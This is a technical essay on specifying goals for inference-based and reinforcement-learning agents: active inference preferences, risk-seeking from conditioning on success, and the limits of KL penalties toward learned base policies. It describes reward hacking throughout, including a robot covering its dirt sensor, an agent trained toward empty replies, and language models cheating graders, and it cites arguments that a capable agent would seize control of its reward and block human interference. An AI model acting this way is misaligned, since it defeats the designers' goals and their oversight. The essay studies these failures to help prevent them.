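The designers could instead state their preferences over the condition of the floor. Suppose they give a clean floor a preferred probability of 0.9 and measure risk by comparing predicted and preferred states. Cleaning then scores 0.37, of which 0.33 is ambiguity. Covering the sensor scores 1.36, because the robot predicts that the floor will probably stay dirty. The robot now chooses to clean because cleaning has the lower score.

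This protection depends on the accuracy of the robot's model. If its observation model treats a low reading as evidence of a clean floor even when the sensor is covered, the robot will infer that the floor is clean each time it covers the sensor, and may come to believe that covering the sensor cleans the floor. A second sensor could expose this error about the world. If the robot's preferences were over readings instead, a second sensor would show it that the floor was dirty, but the dirt would have no bearing on those preferences.

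Champion and colleagues also consider preferences over states safer, but for a mathematical reason. Any preference distribution over states implies one over observations: multiply the preferred probability of each state by the chance that it produces a given observation, and add up the results. The reverse does not always work. They give an example with two states and two observations:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
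|---|---|---|
| Probability of observation 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of observation 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose a designer wants observation 1 with probability 0.8. Even if the agent were always in state 1, it would see observation 1 only 60% of the time. Solving for the preferred state probabilities gives 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities. With this observation model, the preferred probability of observation 1 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A designer can choose preferences over observations freely only if each state always produces its own distinct observation.

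Champion and colleagues acknowledge that active inference remains coherent under this restriction. An agent can work with preferences over observations alone, or over states alone, if it uses the matching formula. The problem arises when a model uses both, or when a designer assumes that the formulas are interchangeable. Expected free energy with risk over states is an upper bound on the version with risk over observations, and the two can rank plans differently. Only the version over states has been derived from the assumption that the agent reaches its preferred distribution, while the version over observations is still justified by its intuitive appeal.

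When a neural network learns its own internal states, nobody may be able to say which of them corresponds to a clean floor, so a designer may have little choice but to specify preferences over observations. Champion and colleagues expect this to often be the more practical option, although it allows more mistakes like the one the robot's designers made.

### Fixed or changing, sharp or spread out

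A designer also chooses whether to put nearly all the probability on one outcome or spread it over several, and whether to use the same distribution at every step or a different one for each. Torresan and colleagues tested all four combinations in December 2025.

Their agents moved around a three-by-three grid, starting in the top left corner with the goal in the bottom right. They could see where they were but had to learn what each action did. An episode lasted five steps, which left time for four moves. With four possible actions, there were 256 possible plans, only 6 of which reached the goal, by moving down twice and right twice in some order. Sharp preferences put nearly all the probability on a single tile, while soft preferences spread it according to distance from the target. Agents with intermediate targets had a separate distribution for each step, marking out a route, and the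 others had one distribution throughout. Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes.

With sharp preferences and intermediate targets, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on. With soft preferences and the same targets, they learned more slowly and some occasionally failed. Without intermediate targets, success rates fell sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered, and in most later episodes at least 60% of the agents reached the goal. Softness made little difference without the targets. Agents with soft preferences spent 15% of their time on the goal tile, and those with sharp preferences spent 14.2%. The maximum is 20% because the goal is four moves away.

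The agents without intermediate targets learned more about their environment. They found all six routes, while the best performers settled on one and repeated it. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this wider knowledge might help if something blocked a path, though the grid had no obstacles. The best performers also needed a designer to specify the right tile for every step, which requires having already solved the task. Torresan and colleagues point out that specifying a route in advance may be impossible in a more complex environment.

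Torresan and colleagues found that agents without intermediate targets did worse because they sometimes rated failing plans above successful ones. The agents had rarely tried the failing plans and did not know where those plans led. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the preference distribution gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. If the agent is sure that it will be on a wrong tile, the risk for that step is 4.6 nats. If it has no idea where it will be and spreads its prediction evenly over all nine tiles, the risk is only 1.9 nats. A plan that the agent knows will succeed, with three steps on wrong tiles and one at the goal, has a total risk of 13.9 nats. A completely unfamiliar plan of the same length has a total of 7.6 nats, so the agent prefers it.

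An agent that maximised only the pragmatic value would choose the successful plan, which scores −13.9 against −16.4 for the unfamiliar one. The risk also gives the unfamiliar plan a credit of 2.2 nats per step for uncertainty about the outcome, and over four steps this reverses the order. This is the same distraction by information that Wei describes, but it occurs within the risk term, whose name suggests that it measures only the distance from the goal. Intermediate targets prevent it because the successful plan then matches the preferred tile at every step and its total risk falls to 0.3. Torresan and colleagues propose softer preferences as another remedy. In this calculation much sharper preferences would work, but they would have to give each wrong tile a probability below about one in seven million.

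The agents did not fail completely, because they chose the action with the most total probability across all plans instead of following the single most probable plan. Trying a neglected plan also taught them where it led, and in some agents the probabilities of these failing plans fell from about episode 160. But this experience could not correct the preference distribution, which rewarded being at the goal at every step, including the three steps when no plan could get there.

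Torresan and colleagues compare sharp preferences to sparse rewards, soft preferences to dense rewards, and intermediate targets to reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress. In Van Roy's stepping stone example of reward shaping, a small reward for progress keeps the agent from ever moving on to the goal. A badly placed intermediate preference could do the same.

### The dark room

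The best-known objection to active inference is that an agent built to avoid surprise should stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing would surprise it, yet animals don't live like this. The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's priors. An animal expects to be fed, warm and active, so it avoids the dark room because staying there would soon violate those priors.

The reply is mathematically correct. If the preference distribution gives darkness a probability of 0.01, staying in the dark carries a penalty of 4.6 nats per step, and a modest chance of something better is enough to make the agent leave. If it gives darkness 0.9, the penalty is only 0.1 nats and the agent will probably stay. Information gain can also give the agent a reason to leave. An agent with no preferences among ten possible observations has a penalty of 2.3 nats for staying in the dark, and a smaller one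 for any plan that would teach it something. But once there is nothing left to learn, such an agent is indifferent between the dark room and everywhere else.

So the reply depends entirely on the priors, which someone or something has to supply. Evolution plausibly supplies them for animals, because creatures that preferred dark rooms to food would have left few descendants, but an artificial agent has no such history. When Da Costa and colleagues list the advantages of active inference, they describe its priors as "specified by the user". Torresan and colleagues likewise say that a designer generally has to fix the preference distribution in advance, because only a few active inference agents can learn their preferences from experience or demonstrations.

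In larger applications, designers often go back to using a reward function. Torresan and colleagues report that researchers who use active inference in standard reinforcement learning environments commonly include the environment's reward among the agent's observations and make high reward the preferred observation. Any mistake in the reward then carries over into the agent's preferences.

The cleaning robot with a covered sensor is another example of the dark-room problem. The sensor's reading never changes, so nothing surprises the robot, and its preferences are almost perfectly satisfied. Its priors are unsuitable only by the standard of its designers, who wanted a clean floor.

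## Errors that arise from conditioning on success

An inference-based controller that assumes its behaviour succeeded can choose badly even when its reward is right and its model of the world is accurate. Success is evidence both that the controller acted well and that it was lucky, so conditioning on success raises the probability of both.

### A gamble that looks good in hindsight

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, with a uniform prior and a temperature of 1. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives 4 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, so its average reward is 0. The rewards exactly match what the designers want, and the agent knows the probabilities.

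Exact conditioning weights each action by its probability of success, which is proportional to the average of exp(reward) over the possible outcomes:

safe action: exp(1) = 2.72

gamble: 0.2 × exp(4) + 0.8 × exp(−1) = 10.92 + 0.29 = 11.21

The agent therefore gambles with probability 11.21/13.93, or 0.80. Winning contributes 10.92 of the gamble's 11.21, so the agent also concludes that the gamble, if chosen, will win with probability 0.97. The agent's actual average reward is 0.20, whereas choosing by a fair coin toss would average 0.50.

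Levine derives the same effect for problems with many steps. Let V(s′) be the logarithm of the probability of success from the next state s′ onwards. At a temperature of 1, exact conditioning values an action at

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ]

An ordinary planner would use the plain average, E[V(s′)]. The average of an exponential depends mostly on its largest values, so one excellent outcome can outweigh several terrible ones that are far more likely. In the example, the formula values the gamble at 2.42, although its mean is 0. Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) adds that the calculation is similar to conventional risk-seeking control but not identical to it.

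Stronger optimisation makes the problem worse. At a temperature of 5, the agent gambles with probability 0.47, and at 0.5 with probability 0.99.

More observations would not correct the agent's belief that the gamble will win. Its model already contains the correct probability of 0.2, which a long run of gambles would only confirm. The agent gets 0.97 by assuming success, so the error recurs at the next decision.

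### Holding the dynamics fixed

Researchers had identified the fault and a repair by 2018. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) explains that exact conditioning treats the next state like an action, as if it too would "conspire" to bring about a good result.

Writing exact conditioning as an optimisation problem shows how the repair works. Variational inference approximates a posterior by searching for the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from it. For a single decision, that distribution has two parts: a policy π(a) and a prediction q(o|a) of the outcome of each action. Let π₀ be the prior over actions and p(o|a) the true odds. Minimising the divergence from the exact posterior is the same as maximising

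E[ r(o) ] − KL(π‖π₀) − E[ KL( q(o|a) ‖ p(o|a) ) ]

If the search can change both parts, it recovers the exact posterior. The last term is then the penalty for assuming good luck, and it is small. Raising the gamble's chance of winning from 0.20 to 0.97 adds a penalty of 1.45 nats and raises the expected reward from 0 to 3.87. Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives 2.42, the value that exact conditioning assigns to the gamble.

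The repair sets q(o|a) equal to p(o|a). The last term disappears, and the expected reward now depends on the true odds. This leaves the mean reward minus the divergence from the prior, which is the objective of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Its solution multiplies each action's prior probability by exp(mean reward), so the gamble's weight falls from 11.21 to exp(0), or 1.

| | Exact conditioning | Dynamics held fixed |
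|---|---|---|
| Weight of the safe action | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Weight of the gamble | 11.21 | 1 |
| Probability of gambling, temperature 1 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Assumed chance that the gamble wins | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Average reward | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Probability of gambling, temperature 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

In a longer problem, the agent works backwards from the last step. At each step, it averages the next state's value over the true dynamics, adds the immediate reward, and weights each action by the exponential of the result. The logarithm of the total weight is the current state's value, which the agent uses one step earlier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still gives this as the framework's correction.

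The repaired policy makes better decisions but approximates the posterior less closely. It is 1.32 nats from the exact posterior in this example, and an engineer who judged algorithms by that distance would prefer the algorithm that gambles. Levine concedes that the departure from standard inference is "a bit unsatisfying". *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) concludes that planning is a distinct type of inference that matches none of the standard types when the dynamics are stochastic. Nuijten and colleagues, who call the fault "optimistic inference", say that paper's correction follows from the fact that an agent cannot manipulate the noise in its environment.

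In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) uses a posterior over whole policies instead of trajectories, which include luck, and weights each policy by the exponential of its expected return. For a single decision, this also gives the gamble a probability of 0.27, but the two repairs can differ when the agent returns to the same state. In one of Tolpin's examples, stopping gives a reward of 1, while waiting gives no reward and may bring the agent back to the same choice. The posterior over policies gives waiting a probability of 0.27, however likely the return is. The fixed-dynamics method usually includes a bonus for the entropy of the policy, which the agent collects each time it chooses. If waiting leads back to the choice 90% of the time, Tolpin's equations give waiting a probability of 0.78 under this method, so the agent prefers an action that is never rewarded even though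 it doesn't assume good luck.

### Asking for a high return

A similar fault appeared in methods that do not use an optimality variable. A Decision Transformer is a neural network trained on recorded trajectories to predict which action came next, given the current state and the total reward, or return, that followed. To use it, an engineer specifies a high return and takes the actions the network predicts. If the network were trained on random play in the gamble example, specifying a return of 4 would make it gamble every time, for an average return of 0, while specifying a return of 1 would make it choose the safe action.

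Conditioning on a modest return does not always avoid the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that appear equally often in the recorded data. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half of the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses the other half. A third of the trajectories that earned 1 used the gamble, so a network conditioned on a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would only make the network reproduce that proportion more accurately.

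Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. The fixed-dynamics repair imposes this condition directly, while their method, ESPER, tries to learn to satisfy it from data. One network sorts trajectories into groups and is penalised if a trajectory's group helps a second network predict what the environment will do next. The groups can then reflect the agent's actions but not its luck. ESPER labels each trajectory with its group's average return and trains the policy on those labels.

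They tested this on their gambling task, the board game Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and the puzzle game 2048. The best possible score on each was 1. Conditioning on the raw return scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57, while ESPER scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81. ESPER is one of several repairs. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) also lists methods that use latent variables to separate the agent's influence from chance, and methods that condition on how much better an action is than the alternatives.

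*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that conditioning on success is harmless when a task either succeeds or fails and the designers want the highest success rate. Imitating the actions from successful trajectories then never lowers that rate, even if the environment is stochastic. The policy cannot recreate the luck in those trajectories, but actions that succeed more often also appear more often in them.

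The apparent contradiction with the gamble example, where conditioning on success did worse than a coin toss, comes from how success is defined. If the largest reward counts as certain success, the exponential gives the gamble a success probability of 0.21 and the safe action 0.05. Gambling does raise the agent's success rate, but that rate greatly exaggerates how much the designers value a reward of 4.

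Russo avoids this by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and making the probability of success proportional to the rescaled return. In the example, winning is then certain success, losing is certain failure, and the safe action succeeds with probability 0.4. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.2, so exact conditioning chooses it a third of the time and the average reward rises to 0.67. The agent still assumes that a successful gamble must have won, but this distorts its choice less. A designer can therefore choose the right reward but the wrong success likelihood, because the exponential favors risk in a way that the reward does not.

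The safe version improves slowly. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent starts by choosing them equally often, one round of conditioning raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Engineers can get larger improvements by counting only returns above a threshold as successes. In a simulation with 100 actions, Russo found that moderately high thresholds helped considerably, but with very high thresholds the agent favored actions with volatile returns and poor averages, and performance fell.

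This kind of luck plays no role when a language model writes text without outside input, because each token it chooses only extends the text. A model that imitates successful answers can therefore produce them again, whereas a model that imitates successful actions in a stochastic environment may get a different result.

### Ignorance about the environment

The gambler knew the odds, but an agent may still have to learn them. In that case, an action with a poor average estimate may turn out to be the best one available. The repaired formula does not account for this possibility because it uses only the average.

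This difficulty arises in a test problem from O'Donoghue and colleagues, where one unknown action is worth either +2 or −2 and the others are worth at most 1. The researchers measured regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the best action from the start. The optimal strategy is to try the unknown action immediately. The agent loses 3 if the action is worth −2 and nothing if it is worth +2, so the average regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one, has an average regret of 2.

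Soft Q-learning, the standard algorithm from control as inference, chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. Its regret grows with the number of actions even at the best temperature, and typically grows exponentially at other temperatures. With 100 actions and a temperature of 0.1, it tries the unknown action about once in two million attempts.

K-learning, the proposed repair, averages the exponential over the agent's beliefs about each action's value. For the unknown action at a temperature of 1, this gives (exp(2) + exp(−2))/2, or 3.76, whereas soft Q-learning uses exp(0), or 1. At a temperature of 0.1, K-learning chooses the unknown action 99% of the time. Its regret is at most about 2.2, however many actions there are.

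This kind of average also made the gamble look attractive, but expecting a win there is a mistake because the outcome is drawn afresh each time. Here the average helps, because the unknown action's payoff is fixed and an agent that tries it once can use the result from then on. In larger problems, K-learning approximates this calculation with a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience of an action.

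Tarbouriech and colleagues asked what a genuine posterior over optimal behaviour would look like. Their example is a chain of states with a reward at the far end that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. At every state the agent can continue, with a tiny penalty, or leave with none. The only plans that could be optimal are leaving at once and going all the way.

At each state, considered separately, continuing has a 50% chance of being the best action. An agent that chooses with those probabilities will usually leave partway, which cannot be optimal whether or not the final reward is +1. With 20 such choices, it needs about a million attempts to reach the end. Tarbouriech and colleagues instead condition on the agent's earlier actions having been optimal too. Continuing from the first state is optimal only if the final reward is +1, so an agent that has continued once will continue to the end.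 With this method, the agent reaches the end after two attempts on average.

| Method | Regret with one unknown action | Average attempts to reach the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.5 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 | – |
| VAPOR | – | 1 |
| Soft Q-learning | grows with the number of actions | grows exponentially with the chain's length |

This posterior usually takes too much computation to calculate, so they developed an approximation called VAPOR. It chooses how often to visit each state and action by maximising expected reward plus a bonus for states and actions that are both uncertain and rarely visited. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version matched a standard agent's peak performance with about half as much play. Thompson sampling draws its behaviour from exactly the posterior that VAPOR approximates, which helps explain why this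 old method does so well.

### The repairs in 2025 and 2026

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, add a second yes-or-no variable to control as inference, meaning "the agent is uncertain here". Let u be the probability of that variable, which is the agent's current uncertainty about an action divided by the maximum possible. The agent then plans with the reward

(1 − u) × estimated reward + u × uncertainty

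Earlier methods added a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward. EUBRL also gives the estimate less weight when it is unreliable because it is based on little data. Ma and Lee prove that EUBRL's regret is close to the lowest any algorithm can guarantee over a long run. Their bound holds with high probability in every environment of the type they study, whereas the guarantees for K-learning and VAPOR hold on average over a prior.

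The experiments support EUBRL less consistently than the proofs do. On Chain, a small standard task, EUBRL earned 3,473 on average, compared with 3,158 for Thompson sampling. But an older method that also uses an uncertainty bonus earned 3,465, and the difference between it and EUBRL is within the margin of error. The difference was clearer on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent finds the main reward only by moving right at every step. With random noise added, a version of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run.

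*What Information Buys in Active Inference*, published in October 2026, examines the older formulations without these repairs. It proves that control as inference and standard active inference both keep losing reward at a constant rate if their temperature stays fixed. One reason is that they choose among actions at random and never stop trying the bad ones. Without the randomness, an agent can still fail, because if it always takes the action it rates highest, a few unlucky results can make it abandon the best action permanently.

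Active inference's information bonus should prevent this, but it shrinks too fast. When the number of times an action has been tried grows 100-fold, the typical error in its estimated value falls by a factor of 10, but the expected information gain falls by a factor of about 100, so the bonus soon becomes too small to offset an underestimate. Taking the square root of the bonus and scaling it by the range of possible values corrects this, and the average loss per step then falls towards zero. For a fixed reward, though, the corrected agent's guarantee is no better than that of a conventional method. It has an advantage when someone keeps choosing new goals in response to the agent's data.

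Another part of the bonus fails even if the agent knows the true dynamics and rewards. It increases with uncertainty about the next state, including randomness that learning cannot remove, so the agent can keep preferring a noisy action to a better one.

All the methods that explore well depend on an accurate estimate of the agent's uncertainty. Ma and Lee construct a case with two actions in which EUBRL's prior is wrong and very confident. The agent's uncertainty about the better action is so low that it has little incentive to try it, and with high probability it keeps choosing the worse one indefinitely. Enough observations of the better action would correct the prior, but the agent does not collect them.

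## When the base policy is a learned model of trusted behaviour

Designers often rely on the base policy to limit the harm from a flawed reward. If the base policy produces a behaviour with probability p, an agent that always produces it has a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) nats from the base policy. That is 4.6 nats for something the base policy does once in 100 times and 13.8 nats for something it does once in a million. If p is zero, no finite reward can make the agent produce the behaviour.

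This works well if the base policy is exactly the behaviour that people trust. But usually they only have examples of that behaviour, and they train a model to predict them. The model may then give too much probability to things the trusted people would never do, or too little to sensible actions that happen to be missing from the examples.

### Three policies and no triangle inequality

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) analyse the first of these faults in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Let τ be the trusted policy, π₀ the base policy learned from it, and π the agent's policy. Training the base policy makes KL(τ‖π₀) small, and regularising the agent keeps KL(π‖π₀) small. But safety depends on KL(π‖τ), which neither step controls directly.

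With ordinary distances, the triangle inequality ensures that two points close to a third are also close to each other. KL divergence does not obey this inequality, and Cohen and colleagues show that KL(π‖τ) can be infinite however small the other two divergences are.

Suppose the cleaning robot learns its base policy π₀ from human cleaners, whose policy τ never covers the dirt sensor. The model predicts them almost perfectly but gives covering the sensor a probability of 1%. Then KL(τ‖π₀) is only 0.01 nats, because it averages over what the cleaners do, and they never cover the sensor. A robot that copies the model exactly is 0 nats from π₀ but infinitely far from τ. A robot that always covers the sensor is 4.6 nats from π₀, so a limit of 5 nats would allow it.

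The KL penalty also preserves faults in the base policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the base policy sometimes produces bad outputs, so does the best policy under the penalty. Any policy that produces them less often than this best policy scores worse on the regularised objective.

### Why more data helps so slowly

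Cohen and colleagues study an idealised model, Solomonoff induction, to see whether a better model would solve the problem. This form of Bayesian prediction assigns every computable hypothesis a prior of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, so shorter programs start out more probable. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that specifies x.

In their setting, the predictor is trained on the actions of trusted people for some time and then serves as the base policy for an agent that maximises a utility function U. An event is any condition on the history so far, such as "it has just snowed", and is unprecedented if it has never happened before. The KL divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, for the observations that make it largest.

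Theorem 1 applies when an unprecedented event E occurs. Let h be the history up to that point and P(h) the probability that the predictor gave it. Let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve from there, according to the predictor. Then for any value v below V*, there is a policy π with expected utility above v and

KL(π‖π₀) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × P(h)) bits

The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The last term is harder to interpret, but adjusting v can make the product a simple number, though this may reduce utility. The bound does not grow with the number of remaining actions, and it holds even if the trusted people would never behave like π.

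The proof takes any program that predicts the trusted people and adds an instruction to it. For example, the new program might predict that people will behave as usual until the first snowfall and then maximise U. If the added code takes Δ bits, the new program's prior is 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until it snows, so data from before then can't change this ratio. Making the same addition to every program gives a set of programs that together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior when it first snows. The base policy therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it, so the divergence is at most Δ bits.

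The agent incurs this divergence only once. It can imitate the base policy with no divergence until something unprecedented happens, then use all the divergence it is allowed to switch to a different policy. Suppose Δ is 500 bits, or about 350 nats. A lifetime limit of 20 nats would rule out the switch, but an average limit of 0.001 nats per action would permit it for an agent that takes 350,000 actions. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step.

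More training data increases only K(E), and does so very slowly, as simple events occur and stop being unprecedented. Reaching step one billion, for example, is an unprecedented event with a short description, and later round numbers have descriptions that are hardly longer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. That event may be so far away, though, that an agent with a limited lifetime never reaches it. Their more practical argument is that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

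The theorem proves that a high-scoring policy is attainable, but not that such a policy is harmful. To support the claim of harm, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that a very capable agent with an imperfect reward would do best by taking control of the reward and preventing people from interfering.

They also show that a different measure of closeness could be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 on this distance would let the robot cover its sensor 10% of the time, even if its base policy were a perfect copy of a cleaner who never does so. The KL divergence would be infinite in that case.

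### The silent teacher

To test whether real models behave like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model built only to predict text, played the student and served as the teacher's base policy. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

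A fixed penalty per token did not work well because either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The agents drifted towards saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies, so a silent exchange earned a high total reward. The agent with a budget of 20 nats used much of it early on to establish the pattern of silence, after which staying silent used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more rewards. The agent with 10 nats could not guarantee empty replies, but it still used most of its budget to make them more likely.

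GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimised teacher:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model v. 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

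A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does about one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of real teachers than from the model of them, as the theory predicts. This is their judgement, as they did not measure how often such conversations occur in the training data.

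Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the same total divergence budget left empty replies about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. The average divergence per token halved, but the agent had more time to benefit from the switch.

The experiment did not test the theory's claim that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. Silence is simple and probably close to optimal for this reward, but its simplicity does not result from its optimality. The agents also changed their behaviour near the start, so the experiment did not show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event. It does show that a small total budget can be enough to lock a predictive model into a simple pattern that its training data rarely contain.

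### When the base policy is too narrow

A learned base policy can also be far too certain about what to do in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in robot control. The paper studied base policies in which a neural network takes the current state and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over actions. Engineers usually fit such a network by making the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible.

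This gives the network no incentive to report high uncertainty in states that the expert never visited. Its variance ought to be larger there, but Rudner and colleagues found that it collapsed towards zero. For an agent with mean μ and variance σ², and a base policy with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

The penalty has the base policy's variance, σ₀², in its denominator. If the agent's variance is 0.01 and its mean differs from the base policy's by 0.5, the penalty is 1.9 nats when σ₀² is 1, 12.5 nats when it is 0.01, and 128 nats when it is 0.001. The penalty's gradient also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². When σ₀² is small, the agent therefore learns mainly to copy the base policy, even in states where the base policy's predictions are unreliable.

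Rudner and colleagues tested this by changing only the base policy's variance. They took a policy whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance on simulated walking tasks and fixed its variance at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew very large, training became unstable, and the agent's returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

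A second test used 25 demonstrations to train a simulated robot hand to open a door. All the base policies had the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time on its own. With variances from standard neural-network methods, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain farther from its data, the success rate was nearly 100%.

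The neural networks in these experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, but this did not solve the problem. A minimum prevents the penalty from becoming infinite, but the variance must actually rise in unfamiliar states for the agent to ignore the base policy's bad predictions there. Averaging several networks did not reliably raise the variance in those states. The Gaussian process did, but it required more computation. On one walking task with 15,000 data points, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

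Rudner and colleagues want the base policy to be uncertain in new situations so that the agent can explore, whereas Cohen and colleagues worry that the agent will exploit this uncertainty. They differ because the rewards in their examples differ. The robot hand was rewarded only for opening the door, which was what the researchers wanted, and a failed attempt in simulation did no harm. The teacher's reward was a poor stand-in for good teaching. How uncertain the base policy should be therefore depends on how far the designers trust the reward in situations they have not seen, and the demonstrations contain no information about that.

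### Penalties in recent language-model training

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were regularised towards a predictive base policy, and the conference version by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) repeats this. The generalisation is no longer safe, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some newer projects omit the KL penalty, citing the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo.

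Engineers who do use the penalty have trouble finding a strength that prevents reward hacking and still lets the model improve. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all showed similar reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge that wasn't used in training. In the coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a strong enough penalty did eliminate cheating on the grader under the prompt used in training, down from 49.8% of the time without a penalty, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. The weights in the two studies are not directly comparable because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the reward.

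The penalty depends on how unusual a behaviour is under the base policy, not on whether it is good. Suppose the base policy finds an excellent solution once in a million attempts and a way to cheat once in a thousand. Making the solution certain incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats and making the cheat certain incurs 6.9, so any limit high enough to allow the solution also allows the cheat. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports this problem in standard reinforcement learning tasks. When the best policy was far from the base policy, often no penalty strength blocked hacking without also blocking the improvement.

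A related problem arises when an automatic checker gives every accepted answer the same reward. The KL-regularised optimum then keeps accepted answers in the same proportions as the base policy. If 5% of the base policy's accepted answers are cheats that fooled the checker, 5% will still be cheats at the optimum. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) concludes that the KL penalty is "not a free defense", because it helps only when the base policy's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one of its experiments, training without the penalty made cheating less common than in the base policy. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

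The penalty is also meant to preserve the variety of the base model's answers, and here too the direction of the divergence matters. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both directions during training. As the penalty increased, KL(π‖π₀), which it targets directly, fell sharply, but KL(π₀‖π) fell much more slowly. The trained model still wrote things the base model might write, but it abandoned many of the base model's ways of reasoning. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), preserving variety is useful if the base model is already capable, but can hold back learning if it is weak.

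Another option is to put the caution into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Policies trained with it did better without a KL penalty, even though they moved far from the base policy, whereas policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty. Lowering the reward for a suspicious answer can have the same effect as lowering its base probability, but someone must still decide which answers are suspicious.

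### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit and changing how the base policy handles uncertainty. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). A standard Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its hypotheses about the demonstrator, the trusted person it imitates. The pessimistic imitator in this design instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

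Suppose the robot reaches a carpet for the first time and has two plausible models of the human cleaner:

| | Thorough | Quick | Covers sensor | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, posterior 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Model 2, posterior 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |
| Bayesian imitator | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |

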